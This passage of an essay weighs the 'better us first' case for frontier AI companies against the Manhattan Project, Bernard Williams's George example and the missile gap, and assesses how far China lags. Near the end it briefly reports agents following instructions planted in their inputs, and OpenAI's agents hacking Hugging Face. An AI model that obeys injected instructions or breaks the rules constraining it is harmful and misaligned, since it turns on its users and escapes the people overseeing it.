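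This is almost the same as the wartime argument, but it applies to a country or a group of countries rather than a single company. The United States already had several companies at the frontier when Amodei wrote the essay. If the goal is for democracies to lead, it isn't obvious why they need Anthropic in particular, unless it widens their lead or uses it more safely. Export controls might do more for the lead, and people can campaign for them without training a model. The argument about democracies therefore depends on the claims about research, norms and policy to explain why Anthropic should exist.

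Amodei also asks for restraints that a believer in "better us first" might resist. He wants independent experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He wants the government to be able to block the release of any model that fails, and he doubts that AI can safely be left entirely to governments or to companies. Later in the year he called for the industry to slow down.

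### The companies' reasons and the six premises

| Premise | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would be built anyway | Not needed in 2010 | Altman thought so in 2015; by 2023 OpenAI also thought a permanent stop undesirable | The condition of the "calculated bet"; "inevitable" in Amodei's words |
| A worse rival could be first | None at the founding | Google, then any sole controller; an autocratic regime by 2023 | Developers less focused on safety; autocratic states |
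| A lead gives control | A joint project would have nobody to lead | A place at the cutting edge gives influence over AGI's effects | A place at the frontier gives influence on norms and policy; a lead of three years could be decisive between states |
| The lead would be used to reduce danger | Careful science under international oversight | Wide access, gradual release, slowing down together | Safety research, better norms and laws, a coalition of democracies |
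| Incentives would keep the builder careful | A public body would replace competing firms | A mission and a structure meant to restrain profit | A governance trust, plus outside testing and regulation |
| The builder would stop if the case failed | Inspectors would watch for unsafe projects | A promise to help a careful project that is close to AGI | A promise to sound the alarm if safety proves unsolvable |

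DeepMind's column describes its founding plan and Hassabis's proposals for an international system, rather than the company's conduct as part of Google.

The companies have written a lot about what they would do at the frontier but little about whether AI would arrive without them. Altman gave the question one sentence in 2015, and Askell and colleagues put it in a conditional clause. In *Core views*, Anthropic did give evidence that AI would progress rapidly, mainly that models had improved predictably with more computation, and it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. But that forecast was for an industry that included companies like Anthropic, so it doesn't show how much slower progress would be if they stayed out.

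OpenAI's founders feared Google, then worried about Musk, and the company later warned of autocratic regimes. Each fear may have been reasonable when it arose. But the conclusion that OpenAI should build stayed the same as the rivals changed, much as the MAUD Committee found a reason to want the bomb even if the war with Germany ended before it was ready. One test of such an argument is whether its author can name a rival whose disappearance would change the conclusion. Based on its 2026 principles, OpenAI would have trouble naming one.

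### Who made the comparison with the bomb

Altman has drawn the wartime comparison most freely. He used the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" mainly to describe a concentration of talent, though he expressed the fear of a rival in the sentences before it. Over dinner in the summer of 2019, he told Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, that OpenAI aspired to the Manhattan Project's level of ambition. The newspaper published the remark in a 2023 profile of him. He also paraphrased J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, as saying that technology happens because it is possible. That claim goes further than Frisch and Peierls did. They thought that someone might build a bomb because it was possible and because there was a war.

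At Anthropic, the comparison came from staff. Roose reported that some of them likened themselves to modern Oppenheimers. They seem to have been referring to the moral weight of the work. The company's own documents mostly use other comparisons. *Core views* compares AI's likely impact with that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and the cost of training it with that of the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider. Amodei does compare AI with nuclear weapons, but for their effect on world politics. He thinks the best model for regulating AI today is the agency that certifies aircraft, and that rules like those for nuclear materials might become necessary later. Hassabis chose CERN, which owns the Large Hadron Collider and has never been in a race to build a weapon.

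## Would it be built anyway?

Altman's paraphrase of Oppenheimer, that technology happens because it is possible, doesn't cover when it happens or who pays for it. Someone who says that a technology "would be built anyway" might mean any of three things:

- Somebody will build it eventually.
- Somebody will build it soon.
- My joining won't bring the date noticeably closer.

People often treat evidence that somebody will eventually build a technology as proof that their own work doesn't affect when it is built.

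A safety-focused company's argument depends on the claim that AGI would arrive about as soon if the company stayed out. Suppose a researcher thinks AGI will arrive in 2035 if she stays out of the field and in 2033 if she joins. She can be right that AGI is coming soon and still, by joining, give up two years in which people might have solved alignment. A forecast of 2033 doesn't help her much in deciding whether to join if it assumes that she will.

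The claim that joining changes little also can't be too strong, because if joining changed nothing, it couldn't make anything safer. The builder has to believe that its presence affects how carefully people work but hardly affects how fast. That could be true, but it's a fairly specific belief, and evidence that AI is coming doesn't support it.

### The reasons the bomb's builders gave

James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, sat on the MAUD Committee. According to *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*, by his biographer Andrew Brown, Chadwick realised in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "not only possible – it was inevitable". He explained in a 1969 interview that the ideas could not stay confined to Britain, that everybody would think of them before long, and that some country would act on them. He started taking sleeping pills that spring and said he hadn't missed a night in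 the 28 years since. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

Chadwick's reasoning is good evidence that somebody would eventually build a bomb, but it doesn't show when, or that the date would have been the same without Britain's help. He was also recalling his prediction long after it had come true.

The interview appears in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) searched Rhodes's book for the reasons people had for building something so dangerous. One was that nobody can stop scientific discovery or limit it to benevolent discoveries, and another was that the enemy would build the bomb. Tallarita also found that states came to treat nuclear weapons as signs of national power, and that even people who understood the danger couldn't quite believe in it. The chemist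 Frederick Soddy told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled the energy in heavy atoms could destroy the earth, but he didn't think it likely. Tallarita admits that he thinks about AI in the same way, and has worried about superintelligence since 2015 without changing how he lives.

Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, someone is extremely likely to build it, for some of the same reasons. He adds that inevitability makes it pointless to ask whether one should build it. But the question would be pointless only if it also didn't matter when superintelligence is built or who builds it, and "better us first" depends entirely on the claim that it matters who builds it.

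The argument from discovery is also weaker for bombs than for physics. Hahn and Strassmann could split uranium on a laboratory bench, and somebody else would surely have done so within a few years. A bomb needed separation factories, which a government had to decide to pay for. The wish for a marker of national power can hardly explain the first bomb, since a weapon becomes one once another country has it. If anything, this suggests that building the first bomb gives other countries a reason to build their own.

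### What only the United States paid for

The philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $1.83 billion, about $30 billion in 2016 money. About 60 per cent of the budget went on separating isotopes. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, nearly one in every thousand Americans, and about half a million worked on it at some point. The US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information compares the industrial base the project created with the American car industry of 1945.

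The other powers committed far less. According to Ord, the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, and Japan's had about 100 researchers. The Department of Energy (2010) judges that Britain lacked the resources for a full programme while it was fighting for survival. Chadwick at first wanted to build the bomb in Britain. His younger colleague Mark Oliphant saw at once that it would take American resources, according to Times Higher Education's *How the Bomb's creator learned to love the United States*, and Chadwick soon agreed. So in practice, the "some country" in Chadwick's prediction was the United States, at least during the war.

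It is less clear whether other countries could have paid for a bomb than whether they did. Ord notes that Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, but Popp, de Klerk and Reed, in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, conclude that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's technical and economic reach. The United States could afford the project, which cost about as much as nine days of its war spending, but it still needed a reason to pay for it. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that, because American strategy put Europe first, the government would have rejected a very expensive project that was no help against Germany.

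Frisch later explained, in a passage Ord quotes, that he carried on because Britain was at war, the idea was "reasonably obvious", and some German scientists had very probably had it too. Some of the ideas behind the bomb were obvious. Once news of fission was out, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. But the central idea of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, a bomb that used fast neutrons in uranium-235, was much less obvious than Frisch thought. The Americans worked for two years without considering it, until the British told them, and Ord's sources suggest that the Germans never considered it.

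### How much difference one person or country made

Ord thinks several individuals may have shifted the date of a working bomb by as much as a year or more. Lyman Briggs, who chaired Roosevelt's Uranium Committee, had received Britain's MAUD report and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant flew to America to find out why nobody had replied, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results. The two then pressed the case in Washington. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the next three years, when it was fully committed, as it had in the three years before.

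Einstein's importance is more disputed. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, an essay on his correspondence with Roosevelt, raises the possibility that without it there would have been no nuclear weapons, or at least none by mid-1945. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *If Einstein Had Never Been Born, Would We Still Have Nuclear Weapons?*, thinks he mattered less than people suppose. The sequence of events seems to support Wellerstein. Einstein's letter led to a small, slow committee, and the large programme came only after the British findings arrived.

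Ord considers it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without the British programme. General Groves called British help "helpful but not vital", but also said that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. If Ord is right, the bomb was built much sooner because Britain decided to join, although Britain supplied little of the money.

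The project would probably have found someone else to do the work of most of its half million people, but not of a few dozen. Construction workers came and went in huge numbers. Scientific work took only about 8 per cent of the budget, but no country could have found many more first-rate physicists during the war, whatever it paid. The plutonium bomb depended on implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and Ord doubts that it would have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. He warns that his list of influential people is biased towards those whose influence is easy to see.

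### Would the Soviet Union or Britain have followed?

In *Richard Rhodes*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Rhodes thought the bomb would have been "essentially inevitable" even if the Second World War had never happened. But he thought it might have taken longer, because the programme's urgency came from the belief that Germany had already started work on one.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, but neither date shows when those countries would have built one alone. The dates therefore can't settle the obvious objection that a few years' difference hardly matters if others were close behind. Soviet scientists learned about plutonium bombs by spying on the Americans in 1943. They had also wrongly believed that a reactor would need enriched uranium, and corrected this only after spies reported that the Allies were using natural uranium. British scientists had worked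 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

The Manhattan Project also showed every other government that the bomb worked, which they could not easily have paid to find out. Ord compares their position before then to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. A government had to commit resources without knowing how much the bomb would cost, and would lose everything it had put in if it stopped before finishing, so most committed little. Hiroshima removed the uncertainty, and the Soviet Union immediately scaled up its programme.

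So the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union get the bomb by 1949, and without it a Soviet bomb would presumably have come later. A peacetime American programme might have produced a bomb first. A reasonable guess is that the wartime effort brought the first bomb forward by several years, though nobody can check it.

Frisch and Peierls wouldn't have counted speeding up the bomb's arrival against their argument, since a counter-threat is useful only if it arrives in time. An AI company that worries about alignment has to consider a drawback that they didn't, because if it brings the technology forward by a year, there is a year less to work out how to build it safely.

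### Did safety-focused companies speed up AI?

The argument that frontier AI companies sped up AI development starts with OpenAI. Its founders were afraid of DeepMind, so they founded a well-funded competitor, which hired Sutskever away from Google and drove up pay for the researchers both labs wanted.

OpenAI then built GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Both are language models, which learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for, and its success persuaded much of the industry that making models bigger was worth the money. Dario Amodei led much of this work. He and several colleagues also showed in early 2020 that a language model's errors fall predictably as the model, its data and its computing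 power grow, so a company can estimate how much a larger model will improve before paying to train it. Amodei and others on these projects worried about AI safety at the time, and they founded Anthropic in 2021.

They had safety reasons for the work, including the one Anthropic later gave, that some safety methods work only on large models. Some researchers also feared a "hardware overhang." If everyone holds back while chips improve, someone may later use all the accumulated computing power at once, making capabilities jump instead of rising gradually. This argument assumes that someone will build the technology anyway and that chips improve at the same rate whether or not AI companies buy them. The second assumption looks doubtful now that AI companies are among the chip industry's most important customers.

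Anthropic's founding then added another competitor at the frontier, with its own investors and need for revenue. Critics argue that by scaling up GPT and then starting a rival company, the founders shortened the time available by more than their safety research could make up for.

The reply is that capable people and money would have gone elsewhere. Anthropic's founders could easily have raised money from ordinary venture capitalists, as others who left OpenAI did. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they would have advanced the frontier there. Google developed the transformer, the basic design of these language models, published it in 2017, and had the money and staff to scale it up. Amodei also argues that a general refusal to do the work would leave it to the people who ignored the refusal.

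The reply works better for Anthropic as a company than for its founders' earlier work. By 2021, unlike in 2018, the value of large models was fairly widely known, so money and engineers were already moving towards them. Small teams made the important breakthroughs by following directions that were unpopular until they succeeded. If Alec Radford, lead author on the first two GPT papers, had worked on something else, the field might have been delayed by only a month, but a year or more seems quite possible. Google had everything it needed, which suggests that it would have built similar models eventually, but it was slow to release a chatbot to the public until competition from OpenAI pushed it to.

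As with Hiroshima, a demonstration can speed up the efforts of people who never worked for the company that made it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Many researchers had been trying similar approaches. Once o1 had shown that the method worked, companies put far more money into it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model four months after o1's release. The short gap could mean that DeepSeek was nearly there anyway, or that knowing a method works is most of what a competitor needs. The evidence doesn't settle the question, and much of the disagreement about acceleration depends on which explanation people find more natural.

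It seems likely that OpenAI sped up AI development substantially between 2018 and 2022, and that some of Anthropic's founders played a large part in this. Anthropic's own effect on the pace since then is harder to judge, and probably smaller. There are no good estimates of either effect in years.

Anthropic also cannot easily deny that it speeds up AI development, because it claims to influence the industry's norms. If it can change how carefully other companies work, it can probably change how fast they work too. Competitors watch its models' capabilities at least as closely as its safety practices, and customers reward capability more reliably than safety.

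### The Claude that Anthropic held back

In 2022 Anthropic acted as though its choices affected the speed of AI development. It kept the first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, which makes most sense if it thought a release would excite the public and investors and push competitors to hurry.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about half a year after Anthropic had finished training Claude. ChatGPT gained a huge number of users within weeks, Google treated it as an emergency, and investment in the industry rose sharply. In February 2023, Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that OpenAI's executives had rushed ChatGPT out partly because they feared rivals would release chatbots first. Anthropic opened Claude to customers that March, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4.

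Someone who thinks the technology was inevitable will point out that Anthropic's restraint gained about six months and left the market to OpenAI. But the same events suggest that a single release can set off a race. If so, Anthropic probably delayed that race by a few months, which is a respectable result for one company acting alone. Roose's report complicates both readings. If OpenAI was reacting to chatbots that rivals hadn't yet released, then competitors added pressure just by existing, and Anthropic was one of them even while it held Claude back.

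Anthropic's policy could last only while its models were ahead of what the public could use. After ChatGPT was released, holding Claude back no longer prevented anything, and the argument that the technology would be built anyway applied in full.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote the best-known case about taking a job that someone worse would otherwise take, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), his attack on the view that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. In Williams's example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and he has small children. An older chemist offers him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will exist even if George refuses,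 and that the job will then certainly go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. The older man is making the offer partly because this other chemist alarms him.

A utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job, because his family gains and the weapons take longer to develop. Williams thought this was probably the wrong answer, and certainly not an obvious one. The utilitarian answer assumes that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so George is responsible for the zealous chemist's work as well as his own. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments his life is built on, and the utilitarian asks him to drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

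Williams accepted that consequences sometimes outweigh other considerations. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting one, and if he refuses, a captain will have all twenty shot. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot. The captives want Jim to accept, and he knows exactly what will happen if he refuses. An AI company that believes it is preventing a catastrophe would like to be in Jim's position, but it lacks his certainty and the consent of the people at risk.

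If someone else would have done the same work equally well, George makes the world no worse by taking the job, and it would be unfair to blame him for every death the weapons cause. Replaceability removes an objection to taking the job, but his only reason to take it is still the salary.

George's positive reason is that he will work more slowly than the other man. If he tries to outdo his rival once he is in the laboratory, the older chemist has gained nothing by hiring him. This reason is weak for AI companies, because a company that wants to stay at the frontier can't work slowly for long. It has to point to some other benefit, such as better safety research, and show that this outweighs the harm of the extra speed.

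George also fills a job that already exists. An engineer who joins Anthropic is in a fairly similar position, but its founders were not, since they created hundreds and later thousands of new jobs. And the zealous chemist who loses the post to George goes to another laboratory, so both men end up working in the field. Williams's case avoids these complications because he stipulated a single job and a replacement who was certain to take it if George refused.

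Critics of the AI companies sometimes make a blunter comparison, with murder. If several people are planning to kill Bob, their plans don't make it acceptable for someone else to try, even if that person is slightly less likely to succeed. Defenders answer that rules against harm have exceptions when others are already breaking them, as in a just war, and that a company that leaves the race saves nobody if the others carry on. The critics reply that such rules exist because people who stand to profit are bad judges of when an exception applies. This last point seems right, especially for people who assume the technology will be built anyway, since that assumption lets them avoid taking responsibility for building it.

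Refusal can also have effects beyond leaving a job to fill. A hundred refusals by the right people could change a great deal, even if each person is replaceable and may change nothing by refusing alone. Some critics guess that AGI would arrive five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all stopped. None of the three can cause that delay alone, but a company that shut down a profitable business for fear of killing everyone would at least get the attention of governments and its competitors' staff.

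Jacob Coxon is a recent example on a small scale. Ian Prasad Philbrick (2026), in *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?*, reports that Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because Anthropic had a reputation for caring more about safety. He trained its new models until September, then quit, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". Anthropic can presumably replace him. But Coxon's resignation was in the news the next day, whereas George could have turned down his job without anyone hearing about it.

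## Is there a rival, and how close is it?

Bernard Williams told his readers that the other chemist existed, wanted the job and would do more harm in it than George. Real builders have to find out whether they have such a rival, and the second premise, that a worse rival could be first, depends on what they find. In 1941 the Allies were certain that Hitler was worse but could only guess how near he was to a bomb. AI companies are in almost the opposite position. Anyone can try their rivals' products, but it is hard to tell what those rivals want or how careful they are.

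### The German decision of 1942

Two German groups, under the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Kurt Diebner, worked on uranium during the war, and until 1942 they were roughly level with the Americans. That June the German leadership considered whether to attempt a bomb. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and other weapons needed the raw materials and the men. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* dates Hitler's decision against a crash programme to that month. The physicists continued reactor research on a modest scale.

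They also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed in time. After the war the Allies interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a bugged house in England. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) describes their shock at the news of Hiroshima. So Germany didn't believe it was in a race either, and Allied secrecy probably helped to keep it that way, since the German government might have reconsidered if it had known about Los Alamos.

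On 22 June 1942, at about the time of the German decision, Arthur Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He had worked out what a competent physicist in Berlin could do, and assumed that someone there was doing it. This was a sensible place to start, and he was right that the Germans had seen the same possibilities. But his method could not have detected a rival who saw them and decided that a bomb would take too many resources. His warning also supported his request for faster American work, though to his credit he asked for better intelligence in the same memo.

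### How the Allies came to doubt a German bomb

Doubts about the German programme grew over about three years, and different people came to them at different times.

| Date | Who | Belief about a German bomb | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton | Possible in 1943 | What the Americans themselves knew |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence | The programme was going nowhere | A source inside German scientific publishing, Heisenberg's easily traced movements, no sign of large factories |
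| January 1944 | Groves | Unlikely, but too dangerous to dismiss | The British findings, set against German uranium stocks and early interest |
| February 1944 | Stimson | The United States was "probably in a race" | His briefing to members of Congress |
| June 1944 | Stimson | There had been a serious race early on | A second briefing, mostly in the past tense |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit | Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon | Papers that Allied investigators found in Strasbourg |
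| April 1945 | Groves | No longer possible in this war | The capture of most of Europe's uranium ore |

When the Allies "knew" that Germany was not close to a bomb depends on how much certainty one requires, and General Groves required a great deal. In January 1944 he told Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, that he agreed with the British that a German bomb was unlikely. But he said their evidence was indirect and negative, and that while any definite possibility of a German bomb remained, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

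Groves was right that seeing no programme doesn't prove there isn't one, but the harder a programme would be to hide, the stronger the evidence from hearing nothing. Suppose an analyst in 1940 thinks it as likely as not that Germany is building a bomb, and expects a small separation plant to escape notice four times out of five. If she hears nothing, she should lower her estimate only from 50 per cent to about 44. By 1944 she would have known that a bomb takes enormous factories and tens of thousands of workers. If a project on that scale would escape notice one time in ten, hearing nothing should lower her estimate from 50 per cent to about 9. These numbers are invented, but they show how Frisch and Peierls could be right in 1940 that a lack of reports proved little, while British intelligence was right three years later to treat it as strong evidence.

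The Americans' spending was therefore evidence about Germany. The MAUD Committee had estimated that a separation plant would cost £5 million, or about $20 million, which Germany could easily have afforded. The Manhattan Project spent more than fifty times as much on separating isotopes. Each increase in the budget made it harder to believe that Germany, short of materials and under heavy bombing, was secretly doing the same.

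A nine per cent chance of a Nazi atomic bomb is still frightening, and Groves could have defended carrying on at much lower odds. But he would then have been insuring against a remote danger, which justifies less haste than a race does. Stimson seems to have noticed the change, since by June 1944 he was using the race to explain why the project had begun. The project's workforce peaked that month. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left because there was no German bomb to prevent.

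### What it would have cost to find out

The Allies didn't set up a proper scientific intelligence mission until the autumn of 1943, about four years after Einstein signed his letter, in large part because of secrecy. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the army couldn't tell its own intelligence officers anything about atomic energy, so they wouldn't have recognised a German bomb programme if they had found one. Without firm evidence to the contrary, many assumed that Germany's best scientists had the full support of German industry, and some thought Germany was two years ahead.

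The new mission, Alsos, followed the Allied armies through Europe. Two physicists in Italy, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, suspected that a German bomb would take at least ten years. In Paris in August 1944, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team had published on spare neutrons in 1939, said he believed the Germans had made little progress. The investigators didn't entirely trust him. They found much better evidence in Strasbourg that November, when Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, read the papers of Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The papers described a small research effort that had not yet produced a working reactor, let alone a bomb.

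Even Goudsmit wanted to confirm this, and Groves seems to have relaxed only when his men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt in April 1945. (Some writers have since claimed that Diebner's group tested a nuclear device in Thuringia that March, but few historians accept this.)

Alsos had 114 members at the end of the war in Europe, about one for every 1,100 people building the bomb at the Manhattan Project's peak. More investigators would not have reached Strasbourg sooner, because the German army was in the way. But the Allies could have started earlier with the sources they had, such as Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a German scientific publisher and spied for Britain. They could also have briefed a few intelligence officers on what to look for. The extra cost would have been tiny compared with the project's budget.

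However, better intelligence wouldn't have helped at every date. A perfect spy in 1941 would have reported that the German programme was about as advanced as the American one, which would have strengthened the case for building the bomb. That report would have changed only in June 1942, and Roosevelt approved the full American programme that December. In the roughly six months between, good intelligence might have prevented most of the spending. After that, the Allies could still have learned from it that they had time to consider what the bomb was for.

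### Was the race a mistake?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article presents the Manhattan Project as one of two "mistaken sprints", in which brilliant people wrongly thought they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian enemy. On this view, the United States did not need the bomb to deter Hitler, and the race mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. The project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, which the country could have spent on other parts of the war.

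One reply is that this is hindsight. The scientists had to weigh several possible outcomes, including a Nazi government with the world's only atomic bombs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article largely accepts this, calling the scientists "surely right" to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. The two sides mostly disagree about how much the Allies could have learned later, and when.

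The other sprint was over the "missile gap". In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, weeks after testing a missile that could reach America. A panel advising President Eisenhower soon warned that the Soviets were getting ahead. By the summer of 1958 the CIA and the US Air Force expected them to have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, and possibly by 1959. That would have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, spent seventy hours a week on the problem and didn't join the pension scheme because he didn't expect to live to collect a pension. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four of the missiles, at a time when the United States had about forty.

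The missile gap is in some ways closer to the present argument about AI. The Soviet Union plainly could build long-range missiles and could have built many more, but the Americans were wrong about how many it had chosen to build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had misled them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A new estimate corrected the mistake but had little effect. The government classified it above top secret, and the American build-up continued.

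Two cases that people remember because of how they ended can't show how often such fears are wrong. Some American officials made the opposite error, expecting the Soviet Union to take ten years or more to build an atomic bomb when it took four. Nobody appears to have counted how often each error has occurred.

A rival's honest statements can also fail to reassure. President Nixon publicly gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat and went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history.

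### Google, a rival in plain sight

In 2015, OpenAI's founders could learn about Google's AI work without an intelligence mission like Alsos. Google was a public company, DeepMind published its results in scientific journals, and Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. When they sold the company, DeepMind's founders had asked Google to set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of the work. The board first met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, giving Musk a kind of direct contact with his rival that Compton did not have with Heisenberg during the war.

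DeepMind was certainly a rival, and a close one, since it was probably ahead of everyone else. It was less clear that DeepMind was worse than OpenAI. Shane Legg had called AI the greatest risk of the century, which was as strong a warning as any from OpenAI's founders. Musk feared what Hassabis would do with sole control of AGI. A meeting about safety couldn't settle that, because people's plans for power they don't yet have are hard to check, perhaps even for the people themselves.

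Later events don't clearly support the fear. In 2022 Google had language models good enough for a chatbot but kept them from the public, while OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had commercial reasons for caution, including a search business to protect, so its restraint may have had little to do with safety. Still, OpenAI was supposed to be the careful alternative, and it was hastier than Google the one time outsiders could compare how the two companies released a new kind of AI.

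China is arguably a worse rival than Google, at least for anyone who fears what an authoritarian government would do with AGI, but it is further behind than Google was in 2015. An argument that combines Google's closeness with the danger from China doesn't describe any actual rival.

### What China wants

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They point out that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded in "The most dangerous fiction" (2026) that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

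Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding is about who is making the claim, and people with an interest in a claim can still be right, as refugees from Hitler were right about him. But the finding is a reason to ask for evidence from China itself, especially since Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which would gain from lighter regulation and public money. The US Air Force had a similar interest in 1958. It helped supply the estimates of Soviet missiles, and it would get new missiles of its own if people believed them.

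The evidence from China is mixed. Several Chinese developers say they are trying to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has described AGI as the company's goal since 2023. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a stage on the way to superintelligence. These statements are about as explicit as those of the American companies, so anyone who believes Altman should probably believe Wu too.

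The Chinese government has mostly emphasised using and sharing AI, though its 2017 plan set the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo also called for attention to a kind of AI whose Chinese name can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. But the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 mainly aims to get existing AI into factories, hospitals and public services, and its headline targets measure how widely people use AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that developing AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He urged countries to use open-source AI, and later proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of large developing countries.

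If a government encourages its companies to give their models away, that is only weak evidence that it isn't seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. Open release also suits a country that is behind, because it wins users and makes it harder for the leader to charge for its models, and the country can change this policy once it is ahead. OpenAI's founders, for example, planned to become less open as they got closer to AGI.

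The military evidence is more worrying, though it concerns narrower uses of AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. American armed forces presumably want to do the same, and an army can want this without wanting superintelligence.

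If the American pattern holds in China, the companies' aims matter more than the government's, because the companies do the building. However, the Chinese state has more power to redirect its companies and could quickly decide on a national programme. Belief in a race might prompt it to do so. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. The Manhattan Project couldn't provoke Germany like this, because Germany didn't know about it. Trump, however, has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in public, where people in Beijing can read it.

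### Is China more careless?

A well-meaning rival could still be worse if it carelessly builds a dangerous system. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. AI agents carry out tasks for users, and attackers can plant instructions in the material the agents read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American models. The Commerce Department also promotes American AI, so it would help if outsiders repeated the tests, which they can do because DeepSeek's models are open-weight.

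These tests cover security against misuse, not alignment. Chinese developers have also had to submit public chatbots for a government security assessment since 2023, although the rules mostly concern political content. Calling a rival careless also requires comparing it with the builder. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the attack as evidence that AI systems already break rules meant to constrain them. They add that the Trump administration, despite its talk of dominance, has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. On present evidence, China looks worse on political grounds but not clearly worse on alignment.

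Careless builders could also come from outside China. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the people running several of them dismissed concerns about safety. Hardly any of the projects had the computing power to compete at the frontier, so few could have been first, which the argument also requires of a rival.

### How far behind China is

The usual way to measure China's lag is to take the best Chinese model on some scale of ability and find when an American model first reached the same score. If a Chinese model released in December matches an American model released in May, the lag is seven months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). At the start of 2026 it put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to fourteen. Every model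 at the top of the index in that period was American.

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cited a similar figure of four to eight months for the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap, but they aren't the same. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared scores rather than dates. It found that DeepSeek's models trailed the American ones on almost every test, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

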